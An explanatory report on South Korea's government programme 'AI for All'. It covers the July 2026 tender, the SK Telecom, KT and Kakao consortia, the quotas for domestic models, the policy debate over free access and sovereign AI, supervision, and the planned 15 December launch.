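# AI for All: South Korea's programme of free AI chatbots and agents for every citizen

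## What is AI for All, and how far has it got?

AI for All (in Korean 모두의 AI, which some English reports translate as "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government programme that aims to give everyone in the country free use of an AI chatbot and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as filing an application or making a booking. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) runs the programme under Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon. It supports three competing consortia, which are groups of companies that bid together. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao each lead one. Each consortium develops and operates its own service, chiefly on AI models from Korean companies. As of 6 December 2026, none of the services is open to the general public, but they are due to launch on 15 December.

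The science ministry set out its requirements at a briefing for prospective bidders on 21 July, as reported for iNews24 by 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Every operator has to provide a general-purpose chatbot, comparable to ChatGPT or Gemini, for everyday questions, searches and drafting documents. It also has to provide a public-service agent that finds benefits and services a person could claim, tells them in advance, checks their eligibility and files the application. Each bidder also had to propose specialised agents that drew on its own companies' strengths.

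The essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent are to be free, with no cap on use. Operators may earn money from advertising or charge for specialised or advanced features, so even the original promise was a little narrower than the phrase "free AI for everyone" suggests.

The three services are built on domestic models but may use foreign ones only for tasks that Korean models would struggle with, such as very hard reasoning or handling images and sound. Korean models must account for at least 50 per cent of each service's model use.

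The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) manages the programme with the science ministry. Members of its AI for All task force answered bidders' questions alongside a ministry official in July. The state's main contribution this year is computing power. According to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, the three operators share 512 Nvidia B200 chips to run their models, and from 2027 the government will also pay part of the cost of serving the whole country.

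### Models, tokens, chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question one token at a time, and each token is about a word or part of a word. AI companies measure use in tokens because every token a model reads or writes takes some processor time, so a company can work out its costs from the number of tokens. TechSpot, a technology news site, described the unlimited use in AI for All as access with "no token limits".

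To be useful to a citizen, an AI model needs an app or a phone line, a search function, a way of checking who the user is, and connections to the offices and shops that handle the user's requests. AI for All pays for these additions to the model. Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official at the July briefing, said a short schedule and a modest number of processors could be enough because the operators would build services on existing models. South Korea develops models through a separate programme, the sovereign foundation model project, which produced SK Telecom's main model for AI for All.

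An agent can carry out tasks for the user, while a chatbot only replies with information. If someone needs a doctor late in the evening, a chatbot can list the names, addresses and phone numbers of clinics with night hours, but the user still has to phone them to find out how long the wait is. An agent can phone the clinic, ask how many people are waiting and report back. The ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*, wrote on 30 September that SK Telecom is developing this function. The company also intends it for restaurants, where a phone call may be the only way to learn the corkage fee or the price of a private room.

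The same language model can be used in both a chatbot and an agent. In an agent, the software around the model lets its output trigger actions. The model outputs a proposed step, such as a call or a form to fill in, and the software carries it out and passes the result back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent has to go back to the user.

This way of working makes agents more expensive to run. Each round adds text to read and write, so a ten-step task can use many times the tokens of a single answer. 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, reported that the science ministry left operators room to earn revenue because token use rises as agents grow more capable. Mistakes also matter more with agents, because a user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have made a wrong booking or payment. In September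 SK Telecom was considering asking users for consent a second time before its agent books or pays for anything, with separate authentication for payments.

News reports do not always make clear which of the two they are describing. Bae presented the programme to the Cabinet on 1 December. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), a Reuters story about that meeting, described one service with a chatbot that helps with government business such as taxes and certificates. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), about the same meeting, mentioned both general-purpose chatbots and agent functions that connect with government systems. The Korea Herald's description is closer to the programme's design. The more misleading part of the Reuters story is its reference to a single "service", because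 there are three, all run by companies.

### From the call for bids to a launch date

The whole programme, from call for bids to planned launch, fits into five months.

- 13 July 2026: Bae presents the plan at the government's fiscal strategy meeting, with the long-term aim that every citizen should have an AI agent, as the Electronic Times reporter 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*, recorded. The call for bids opens the same day, for a service to what The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* gave as 52 million residents.
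- 18 August: the ministry announces that six consortia have applied.
- 28 August: the ministry selects the consortia of SK Telecom, KT and Kakao.
- 4 September: the ministry and the three operators hold a joint briefing at the Korea Press Center in Seoul and present their plans.
- October: the month set for the start of beta testing, the trial of an unfinished service before its official release.
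- 2 December: the ministry announces a joint brand for the three services and confirms the launch date.
- 15 December: all three services are due to open to the public.

The three operators were chosen on Friday 28 August, and a kickoff meeting followed on Friday 4 September. The dates are easy to confuse because both events produced headlines naming the same three companies. Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026) accurately reported the meeting as the official start of development, but readers could think the companies had only just been chosen.

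Two of the three consortium leaders, SK Telecom and KT, are telecom operators. The third is Kakao, the company behind the messenger KakaoTalk. South Korea's other big telecom company, LG Uplus, belongs to Kakao's consortium.

The start of the beta is harder to date, because the reports that put it in September were repeating what had been the official plan. On 14 July, Koh (2026) gave late September in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's English-language website. On 18 August, the Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* still gave the end of September. When the ministry chose the operators on 28 August, it said agreements would come in September and the beta after them, and SK Telecom was already aiming for October. TechSpot nevertheless gave September in its report on the selection. The joint briefing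 settled the date as October, as Nam (2026) reported on 4 September in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*.

The December launch date did not change, so the delay shortened the time for testing. A beta in late September would have left about eleven weeks before 15 December, while SK Telecom's plan to begin in mid-October left about two months. Lee Jong-geun had conceded in July, before the delay, that the schedule was tight.

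The beta was not open to everyone either. The ministry had let the operators decide how to open it. Lee said at the July briefing that a company that was ready could admit the whole population at once, and that others could widen access in stages if they agreed a plan with the government. 김 reported at the end of September that the operators planned to start with limited groups of users, monitor user responses and the stability of the services, and open fully in December. SK Telecom planned a closed beta, limited to selected users, to check answer quality and ease of use.

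The early versions were also narrower than the finished services. SK Telecom intended to begin with a chatbot linked to search, and Kakao with a basic chatbot in the first half of October. KT centred its test on a feature that lets people call up its AI inside websites and apps they already use, but did not say how much of that feature the beta would include. Agents that make bookings and submit applications were to follow in stages. A good result in October would therefore be fairly useful evidence about the chatbots, but much weaker evidence about the agents, which are the more ambitious half of the programme.

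### One brand, three services

At the September briefing Bae asked the consortia to cooperate and create a single brand, so that the public would see AI for All as one thing. The brand, announced on 2 December, was the programme's existing name, 모두의 AI. According to *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026), the government and the companies considered several candidates, and SK Telecom, KT and Kakao all liked this one best. People already knew the name, and its meaning suited the purpose.

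Since then "AI for All" has been the name of both the government programme and the joint brand of three products. People can use SK Telecom's A.dot All by phone call and text message, Kakao's Dr. TalkTalk runs inside KakaoTalk, and KT's EeumCube will also run on television. Each service will show the joint brand alongside its own name on the screen. The ministry wants people to recognise the services as government policy, while the companies want to stay distinguishable.

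A citizen who wants "AI for All" will have to choose among three services, because each consortium has developed its own under the joint brand. At the July briefing, the ministry said an operator could link its service to an existing platform, but that just adding a few AI functions to that platform would not count.

### The position on 6 December 2026

The launch is nine days away. On 2 December the three companies were still making final checks of their services' main functions, and the ministry gave no sign of a delay. Nobody outside the test groups has been able to use the finished services, so most public information about them comes from the ministry and the companies building them.

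The price is less certain than the launch date. When Bae told the Cabinet on 1 December that free use would be one of the main attractions, President Lee Jae-myung disagreed. He said that free provision was not very desirable and that the government should find a way to charge without burdening people, according to 최 (2026) in the Electronic Times article *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reported the same day that the government was looking at vouchers and at a "data dividend", which would reward people whose use of the services produces data that can improve Korean AI. The government had not decided on any of this by the time the ministry announced the brand. At an AI hacking competition that day, Bae repeated that the services would be free.

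## Why does the government want citizens to use Korean AI?

AI for All began as an election promise. On 14 April 2025, in the first official outing of his presidential campaign, Lee Jae-myung visited FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips. He promised a "Korean version of ChatGPT" that every citizen could use for free, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025). The chatbot was already called 모두의 AI. He also pledged 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of AI investment and at least 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

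After Lee won the election in June, the National Planning Committee, the new government's transition team, began working out the details. One of its members, Heo Eun-ah, connected the pledge with "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without relying on foreign technology. At the time, the government intended to lead the development of such AI and release it as open source for all citizens to use, according to Financial News' *Heo Eun-ah, National Planning Committee Member "'AI for Everyone', Detailed Plan Announced"* (2025).

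The programme that Bae Kyung-hoon presented at the fiscal strategy meeting on 13 July 2026 gives companies a much larger part. According to 정, he told the meeting, chaired by President Lee, that everyone should learn AI the way they learn arithmetic and Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and be able to use it without worrying about the cost.

### The "AI basic society"

The pledge is part of a larger idea that Lee calls the AI basic society. In March 2025 he spoke of a "basic society" in which the community guarantees the essentials of life. It would need money, and he believed that AI would make it possible, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*. That month he also proposed creating a Korean Nvidia and sharing 30 per cent of it among the public.

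In the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to business leaders on 24 July, Lee (2026) defined an AI basic society more broadly, as one that would guarantee every citizen's fundamental rights more firmly, "from education to healthcare", and leave nobody behind, including small businesses and vulnerable people. The president's AI strategy committee had been a little more concrete in February. In its national action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the committee made the AI basic society one of twelve policy areas and called for a plan to support daily life with AI, including work, welfare and education. Under a different heading, it described a world-class Korean model as the basis for AI for All.

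The phrase therefore covers two promises: that everyone will be able to use AI, and that everyone will share in the wealth it creates. AI for All mostly serves the first. Bae tried to connect the programme with the second in an essay he posted on social media on 2 July (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안*). He expected every citizen to have an agent that would help with research, work and housework and also take part in economic activity. Advanced agents need a lot of computing power, so he suggested that people could earn some of it. If a person's agent made a contribution and others recognised its value, the person would receive points or credits to spend on AI services. Bae called these rewards tokens too, but they are a kind of currency, not units of text.

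The essay was a suggestion, and the hard part would be deciding what an agent's contribution is worth. In a June interview with The Economist, Lee said that returning part of AI's excess profits to the public would need a new mechanism, such as a basic income, but that this was a long-term problem, according to 한 (2026), in *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"*. The data dividend he raised in December is closer to Bae's idea.

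### Equal access

The government's first argument is that some people will fall behind if they cannot use good AI. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports that about 23 million people in South Korea used generative AI in July, but only about 2 million of them, or 9 per cent, paid for a subscription. *해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은* (장, 2026) gives the same total and adds that many of these people used free versions of foreign services, while about a third of citizens used no AI at all.

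Neither article names a survey or a survey date for these figures, or gives a separate count for foreign chatbots. The figures also appear inconsistent, since 23 million users in a population of 52 million would leave more than half the country without AI, not a third. The most likely explanation is that the one-third figure uses a broader definition of AI, which might include voice assistants or translation apps.

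Even so, the figures weaken the access argument as much as they support it. About 21 million people already use a chatbot without paying, and price probably does not stop most non-users, because they can use the same free versions. They may see no need for a chatbot, distrust it or not know how to use it, and another free one would not by itself change that. Korean workers, at least, do not lack access. *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper by 장지연 for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, cited a finding that 51.8 per cent of them had used generative AI for work, against 26.5 per cent in the United States.

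The government replies that free access to foreign chatbots lasts only as long as foreign companies choose to offer it. Kim and Han described AI for All as partly a precaution against higher fees or tighter limits. That worry is reasonable, but it is about what could happen if Koreans depend on foreign companies. Bae's comparison with Hangul and arithmetic raises the separate problem of skill. People learn to read and count through years of teaching, which free access alone does not provide.

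An unnamed industry source who spoke to 장 supported the aim of raising AI skills but doubted that a new service could attract the whole population. The source argued that putting Korean models into the portals and apps people already use would be cheaper and more effective. Kakao and SK Telecom have since partly done this.

The access argument is more convincing for the public-service agent than for the chatbot. People in South Korea generally have to apply for the welfare benefits they are due, a requirement the AI strategy committee wants to move away from. People who do not know that a benefit exists will not apply for it, and may not think to ask a chatbot about it. An agent that alerts them without being asked could help even those with little interest in AI. Foreign chatbots could not easily do this without the same connections to government systems.

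In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, Henry Haggard (2026), a visiting fellow at the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, argued that access is the part of the plan that a government can deliver by decision, because it can choose operators, supply processors and open a service. Whether people gain, Haggard argued, depends on how AI changes their work and the decisions that others make about them. This reservation carries more weight because Haggard is otherwise positive about the programme and the institute distributed the article on behalf of a Korean policy institute.

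### Dependence and national security

Lee gave his best-known answer to critics of sovereign AI in Ulsan on 20 June 2025, soon after taking office. He said that calling Korean AI a waste because ChatGPT exists was like telling Koreans not to farm because Vietnam has plenty of rice. Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025) explained the comparison in terms of dependence: foreign AI may be cheap and good, but a country that stops making its own has to accept whatever terms the seller offers later.

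South Korea starts from a weak position in AI. In 2024 American developers produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese developers 15 and Korean developers one, according to 장지연. Private investment in Korean AI was about $1.3 billion, roughly an eightieth of the American figure. During the election campaign, Kwak Gyu-tae, a professor at Soonchunhyang University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that South Korea should admit it was behind in the basic technology and follow the leaders quickly.

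Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, made a narrower argument about security in a Facebook essay on 21 July 2026. He wrote that a country that relies on others for the whole foundation of the intelligence it uses is helpless when supply stops, prices rise or the other country changes its policy. *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장* (최, 2026) also quotes his observation that the United States and China already treat their own AI as a matter of security.

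Both arguments are good reasons to have a Korean model but weaker reasons to give every citizen a Korean chatbot. A ministry, hospital or power company could run a domestic model on domestic computers even if the public preferred ChatGPT, and the government already pays for model development through a separate project. Lee's comparison has the same limit, because a country can protect its rice farms without giving everyone free rice.

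Offering a consumer service gives companies practice in running a model. Lee Seung-hyun of the AI company Liner, a former official on the government's digital platform committee, told 장 that Korean companies have less experience operating very large services than the large American companies do. If foreign chatbots became unavailable, companies that had already served millions of people could take over sooner than companies that had only trained a model. Lee Seung-hyun also defended the limited use of foreign models as a practical way to keep up quality while Korean companies gain that experience.

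Korea would still be only partly independent, because the operators will use borrowed Nvidia processors and so depend on an American supplier for hardware even when the model is Korean. President Lee also presented AI for All as open to foreign business. In San Francisco, he told American and Korean executives that it would create new demand for the whole global AI industry, and invited them to invest.

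### Data from use, and demand for Korean companies

The case for a consumer service depends more on two economic arguments. One is that a model improves when many people use it. Developers can learn from users' questions where the model fails, and from records of an agent's work which steps succeeded or failed. They can turn this material into tests and training data, and a better model should attract more users. When Koreans use foreign chatbots, foreign companies get most of the benefit. 장 described the programme as an attempt to bring both the demand and the data to Korea.

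장 warned that the processors and money spent on the services and on the model project would achieve less if the operators' records of conversations, agent tasks and faults were not used to develop models. A company that runs its own model, as SK Telecom does, can pass these records to its developers more directly than an operator that uses another company's model. What any operator can pass on depends on what users have agreed to share.

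The services also need users before they can collect the data, but they have to be good before people will leave the chatbots they know. Bae admitted at the briefing on 4 September that citizens already used foreign AI heavily and that AI for All would fail without a clear difference from it, according to 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패*. By 25 November he had tried the service, and he told reporters that it was better than he had expected and could compete with American services "to some degree", as 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다*, reported. Bae is the minister in charge, so his qualified praise is weak evidence of quality.

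The other economic argument is that the state can be the first customer for Korean AI. Kim Yong-beom's essay described the Korean AI market as "locked" rather than empty: companies wait for certain demand before they invest, so nobody moves first. Being the first to adopt a system may be too risky for a single hospital or business. He argued that the state can take that risk in public services and produce working examples, data and trust that private companies can build on. *김용범 “AI시대 국가는 선수가 아닌 심판* (서, 2026) reported that he gave the public-service agent and the opening of public data as the programme's two examples.

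Companies had asked for something similar. At the Ulsan meeting in June 2025, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, urged the government to buy more AI, and Lee called it a very important remark. SK Telecom belongs to SK Group, and the companies that urge the government to buy AI are often the ones that would sell it, though their advice may still be right.

Critics doubted from the start that the state was suited to providing AI to citizens. On the day of Lee's pledge, Ahn Cheol-soo of the rival People Power Party compared it to a public food-delivery app from Lee's time as governor of Gyeonggi Province. Ahn said in Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo* that the app was meant to spare people fees but was inconvenient and uncompetitive, and ended up neglected. He thought governments should prevent monopolies and leave apps to companies. Hong In-gi, a professor of electronic engineering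 at Kyung Hee University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that a government-led model might create demand but could also slow private innovation, as state-led telecom projects had done.

The final design addresses part of this concern, because companies make the apps and the government chose several operators to avoid a monopoly. But Ahn's example was also about an app that people did not want to use, and a privately owned app can have the same problem. 장 also reported a concern that a free national service could take customers from existing paid AI services and concentrate processors and data in a few companies. This could shrink the market for Korean companies outside the programme, even though the programme is meant to create a market for Korean AI.

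### When should the state withdraw?

Kim Yong-beom responded to the fear of too much government by saying the state should be a "market organiser". It should help the market past a threshold that companies cannot cross alone, then leave them to make, sell and use AI. The plan Kim and Han described for AI for All fits this view, with government support shrinking once the services have users and a way to earn money.

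He contrasted this with China, where he said the state invests heavily, removes regulatory barriers all at once and creates demand by giving the whole population large amounts of free use. He argued that South Korea should not follow because that approach leads to state ownership and control. But free use for the whole population is also the central promise of AI for All, so the difference he had in mind must lie in who owns the services and whether the state really withdraws.

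The essay set two tests related to the government's eventual withdrawal. Under the stricter test, the government should not start a programme unless it can sketch a structure that would survive the end of its support. Under the second, much looser test, a programme is justified if the benefit of narrowing gaps between people exceeds the public cost, even if it can never support itself (NewsTomato, *김용범 "AI 시대, 국가 역할은 시장 여는 것*, 2026). Kim thought of the tests as two legs, so a programme that failed one could still stand on the other.

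Each test is sensible, but using both makes failure hard to recognise. The government can defend services that never earn enough to survive by pointing to equal access, and services that do little for equal access by pointing to the market. The president's objection on 1 December to free provision brings the two tests into conflict, because a fee would help the services cover their costs but could deter the people equal access is meant to help.

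## Who runs the services, and how were they chosen?

SK Telecom, KT and Kakao run the services with a total of 49 consortium partners. They won their places in a tender that took less than seven weeks from the call for bids to the result.

### The terms of the tender

When the science ministry opened the call for bids on 13 July, it wanted two or three private companies with experience of serving the public directly, according to Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026). Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official at the July briefing, said the final number would depend on how many bidders looked capable. He expected about ten bids, but six arrived.

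A week before the 11 August deadline for bids, the organisers extended it to 18 August because some personal-data rules had changed (김, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 공모 일주일 연장…연내 출시는 유지*). The ministry still wanted to launch within the year, so the extension left a week less to build and test the services.

Since only the essential functions have to be free, a good deal depends on where the operators draw the line between essential and advanced.

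The 50 per cent minimum for domestic models counts only those that meet the government's standard of independence, for example because the developer trained them from scratch. Korean models from other companies have to supply at least 30 per cent, and foreign models can supply no more than 20 per cent, according to 서 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*. A bidder with no model of its own could meet both Korean minimums with other companies' models. Bids with a larger domestic share scored higher, so a bidder that used the full 20 per cent of foreign models was at a disadvantage, as 박 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*.

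In July the ministry was considering measuring these shares by output tokens, the text a model writes. This would leave out the text a model reads, so if an operator gave a foreign model a long document and asked for a one-line answer, the task would barely count towards the limit.

### How the ministry judged the bids

The written review gave 40 points for the competitiveness of the bidder's AI models and service, 30 for its plan to use the processors and run the infrastructure, and 30 for its development plan. In practice it was a pass-or-fail test. A ministry official told 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논* that the reviewers had decided whether each bid was suitable, mainly on technical grounds. Five of the six bids passed.

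Those five presented their plans at NIPA on 27 August. Each had 25 minutes to speak and 25 for questions, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 발표평가 종료⋯이르면 28일 최종 사업자 공개 [현장]*. The presentations included a video demonstration of a prototype. Bidders could earn up to 50 points in this round for convenience and their plan to win and keep users, 30 for quality and stability, and 20 for their contribution to the Korean AI industry. They could also earn up to three bonus points for the scale of "matching", which in Korean subsidy programmes usually means the resources companies contribute themselves.

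The ministry announced the three winners the next morning. Nam reported that it withheld the scores and rankings at the applicants' request. The ranking matters because, under the ministry's July plan for three winners, the top bidder would get twice as many processors as each of the others.

These weights favoured companies that already reach millions of people. The quality of a bidder's models counted mostly in the first round, which nearly everyone passed. Half the points in the second round were for convenience and users, which gave a telecom company or the owner of KakaoTalk a large advantage. Lee had argued in July that the performance users notice matters more than benchmark scores. That is a sensible priority for a service aimed at everyone, but it makes winning the tender rather weak evidence that a consortium has good models.

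### The losing bidders and the absent ones

MKD, a start-up that failed the written review, had bid alone, offering Keural, a platform that answers questions and automates office work using an organisation's own documents. MKD's chief executive, Kim Min-geun, said the product was proven with business customers and close to the programme's aims (남, 2026, *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*).

Genon, which also bid alone, reached the presentation stage but lost. It had run XENA, a consumer portal for AI agents, since May, and argued that it could quickly turn this into an AI for All service. ESTsoft, the other losing finalist, is a software company known for the ALTools utilities and the ALYac antivirus program. It had seven partners, including the cloud company Megazone, Polaris Office and the Korea Productivity Center, and emphasised its experience with security and widely used software.

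With the scores secret, outsiders cannot tell why Genon and ESTsoft lost. Genon's bid does suggest that having a working product was not enough.

Naver, South Korea's largest mobile platform operator, did not bid. It said it had considered joining but preferred to focus on its existing AI business. Nam reported that Naver also worried about the tight timetable and having to use other companies' models, which would limit its return on investment. The government had eliminated Naver from the sovereign foundation model project in January over doubts about the independence of its model's data, and another setback could have hurt its reputation further. Konan Technology, an AI software company that had also seemed a possible bidder, stayed out to focus on business and public-sector customers, according to 이 (2026), *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동*.

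Naver's absence is a loss for the programme. Naver has its own model and already offers free AI on its platforms, so it and AI for All will probably compete for the same users.

### Who belongs to each consortium

SK Telecom has 19 partners, KT 16 and Kakao 14. The table lists the partners that 남, 서 and Nam named, sorted by main business. It covers all of KT's, 13 of SK Telecom's and 10 of Kakao's.

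| Field | SK Telecom's partners | Kakao's partners | KT's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | none named | LG AI Research | Upstage, Motif Technologies, NC AI |
| Chips and computing | Nota | FuriosaAI, Kakao Enterprise, LG CNS | Rebellions, Lablup, VESSL AI Korea |
| AI software, data and safety | Selectstar, AIM Intelligence, Persona AI | Crowdworks | Saltlux, ActionPower |
| Search and information | Liner | none named | Daum, DeepSearch |
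| Finance | Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Habit Factory | Shinhan Bank | BC Card |
| Health | Goodoc, Soundable Health | Lunit, Seoul National University Hospital | none |
| Education | Elice Group | none named | EBS, Mathpresso |
| Shopping, property and travel | Tmap Mobility | none named | Musinsa, Connectwave, Zigbang |
| Networks and devices | SK Broadband | LG Uplus, LG Electronics | none |

SK Telecom relies least on its partners for technology. It has its own large model and already runs an AI assistant, A.dot. Its partners mostly supply services an agent could use, such as Goodoc's clinic listings or Tmap's navigation.

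Kakao's consortium is closer to an alliance of two groups, Kakao and LG. Kakao contributes its messenger and Kanana models, and LG AI Research contributes its EXAONE models. LG Uplus is to launch a light version of an AI phone service with Kakao this year, according to Financial News' *"AI for All" to Be Built by SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT* (2026). 서 (2026) listed LG Uplus as leading a separate bid in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*, published on the day of the deadline, but the ministry's list that evening placed it under Kakao.

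KT has assembled the widest range of consumer businesses. They include Daum, a web portal with search and news; Zigbang, which lists homes; Musinsa, which sells fashion; and Connectwave, which owns the price-comparison site Danawa. EBS, the public education broadcaster, has teaching material, and Upstage provides its Solar models. KT brought the heads of the 17 companies together on 12 October and plans to admit more companies after the launch, according to 안 (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*.

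The scoring may partly explain why two Korean chip start-ups are involved, Rebellions with KT and FuriosaAI with Kakao. NIPA's Kim Myeong-seon had told bidders in July that working with Korean AI chip companies could earn credit for contributing to the industry, even though the government was lending Nvidia processors.

### The capital rule and start-ups

One of the tender's conditions made it hard for some start-ups to become formal members. *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026) reports that Kim Se-woong, a vice-president of Kakao, said at a seminar on 14 October that the terms were an obstacle for companies with impaired capital. A company's capital is impaired when losses have reduced its net assets below the capital its shareholders paid in.

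Such a rule protects public money from partners that might go bankrupt during a project. But it is a crude test for young technology companies, because many spend investors' money for years before they earn a profit. Korean start-ups also often raise money through preferred shares that investors can later redeem. Accounting rules can treat these shares as debt, so a start-up with plenty of cash may look impaired in its accounts.

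Kakao set up a separate "ecosystem alliance" for start-ups that could not join formally and for companies that arrived later. These companies can help develop the service, and Kakao is preparing a marketplace where outside developers can offer their agents to users. The start-ups' place depends on Kakao, so it is probably less secure than formal membership.

The rule also works against one of the tender's aims. The ministry gave 20 points for contributing to the AI industry, but the rule made it harder to include some of the companies that most needed help. The size of the problem is uncertain because Kim did not say how many start-ups the rule affected, and Kakao has an interest in presenting its alliance as a solution.

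### Supervision after selection

The ministry planned to sign agreements with the operators in September, after a review of project costs. It also set up a working group with them, to meet alongside talks with other ministries about connecting public data, according to *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of “AI for Everyone”* (Han, 2026). The ministry and the operators were also to work together on branding and promotion. Helping to market services it supervises could make the ministry slower to criticise them in public.

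The government scheduled its first inspection for 16 October, when officials were to examine each consortium's beta service and how it would operate. That left two months to fix any problems they found, but the inspection was to be private, so it would not help citizens choose between the services.

The strongest sanction would be to replace an operator. At the July briefing, Lee said the government should not keep supporting a poor service just because it had once been selected, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. He thought the ministry should consider choosing a new company after a yearly evaluation if a service had markedly few users. He did not set a threshold or describe this as a settled rule. The target for the whole programme is at least 10 million monthly active users, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*.

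User numbers would be a poor measure on their own, though they are easy to compare and hard to dispute. Kakao can show its service to almost every KakaoTalk user, and many people may open it once a month out of curiosity. A phone service that helps a smaller number of older people claim benefits could do more good and still rank last on user numbers. User numbers also wouldn't reflect wrong answers and failed applications unless these drove people away.

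The ministry may also struggle to find a replacement operator. Naver did not want to take part on the original terms, the ministry turned down ESTsoft and Genon, and all three of the country's big telecom companies are already in the programme. A new operator would also have to rebuild the connections to public systems and persuade users to switch. The threat of replacement would be more convincing if the ministry kept a credible reserve bidder or made it easy for users to take their records to another service.

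### Three rivals or one state service?

The main advantage of having three operators is that the programme can try different approaches while nobody yet knows how most people will want to use an AI agent. SK Telecom is focusing on phone calls, Kakao on its messenger, and KT on websites and television. A single state service would have had to choose one of these approaches or attempt all three. With three operators, people can also leave a bad service without leaving the programme, and a failure at one company need not stop the others.

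Competition also encourages companies to launch quickly, which suits a chatbot better than an agent that makes payments. Yoon Hyun-sang, who is in charge of planning for SK Telecom's A.dot, said at the October seminar that the company would rather launch quickly and improve the product in response to customers than spend a long time perfecting it. His reason was the pace of global technology companies, so a single Korean service might have faced much the same pressure.

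The programme duplicates work because three teams are building general-purpose chatbots and agents for the same public services. The teams also have to divide a limited supply of processors. A single service could have used all the processors and connected to each government system only once. It would also have been easier to explain to citizens and to hold to account.

The consortia overlap, however. SK Telecom's service uses models from Upstage and Motif Technologies, which belong to KT's consortium, and from LG AI Research, which belongs to Kakao's. The 30 per cent rule encourages this sharing, which spreads income and experience among Korean developers but also means that a fault in one popular model could affect more than one service. The operators also share a brand, and they cannot compete on price while the essential functions are free.

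To reduce the duplication, the government could build the connections to public systems once and offer them to every operator on equal terms. The companies would still compete on how well they use those connections. Kakao has already separated its agent platform from the screen that users see, and Kim said the platform could run behind Government24, the state's online service portal, as well as KakaoTalk.

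Three operators seem a better choice than one for an experiment like this, if the ministry can tell which of them is doing well. It would need to publish comparable figures on completed tasks and errors as well as users, and be willing to drop an operator with poor results.

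## How do people reach the three services?

All three companies say people will be able to use their AI without installing a new app, because each service starts from something people already use.

KT applied to trademark EeumCube on 13 November, and Kakao applied to trademark 톡톡박사 and "Dr.TalkTalk" on 19 November, according to public trademark records found by ZDNet Korea. Earlier reports call KT's service Eeum, which means joining or connection. The "Dr." in Kakao's name translates 박사, a person with a doctorate, so Dr. TalkTalk is not a medical service.

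The trademark filings also list the goods and services each name could cover, but these lists are poor evidence of what people will be able to do in December, because companies tend to claim more in such filings than they have built. Kakao's list includes tax advice and help managing investments, and SK Telecom's includes humanoid robots.

### A.dot All: calling or texting the AI

To use A.dot All, a person calls a set number and talks to the AI, or sends it a text message. SK Telecom wants this to help older people and others who struggle with digital services, according to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). The service will also have an app and a website.

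Kim Ji-hoon, the head of SK Telecom's AI business, described the phone route as "appless" in an interview for 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*. The phone route is separate from another planned feature, in which the AI phones a clinic or restaurant for the user. Users could request that call in the app or by phoning the AI.

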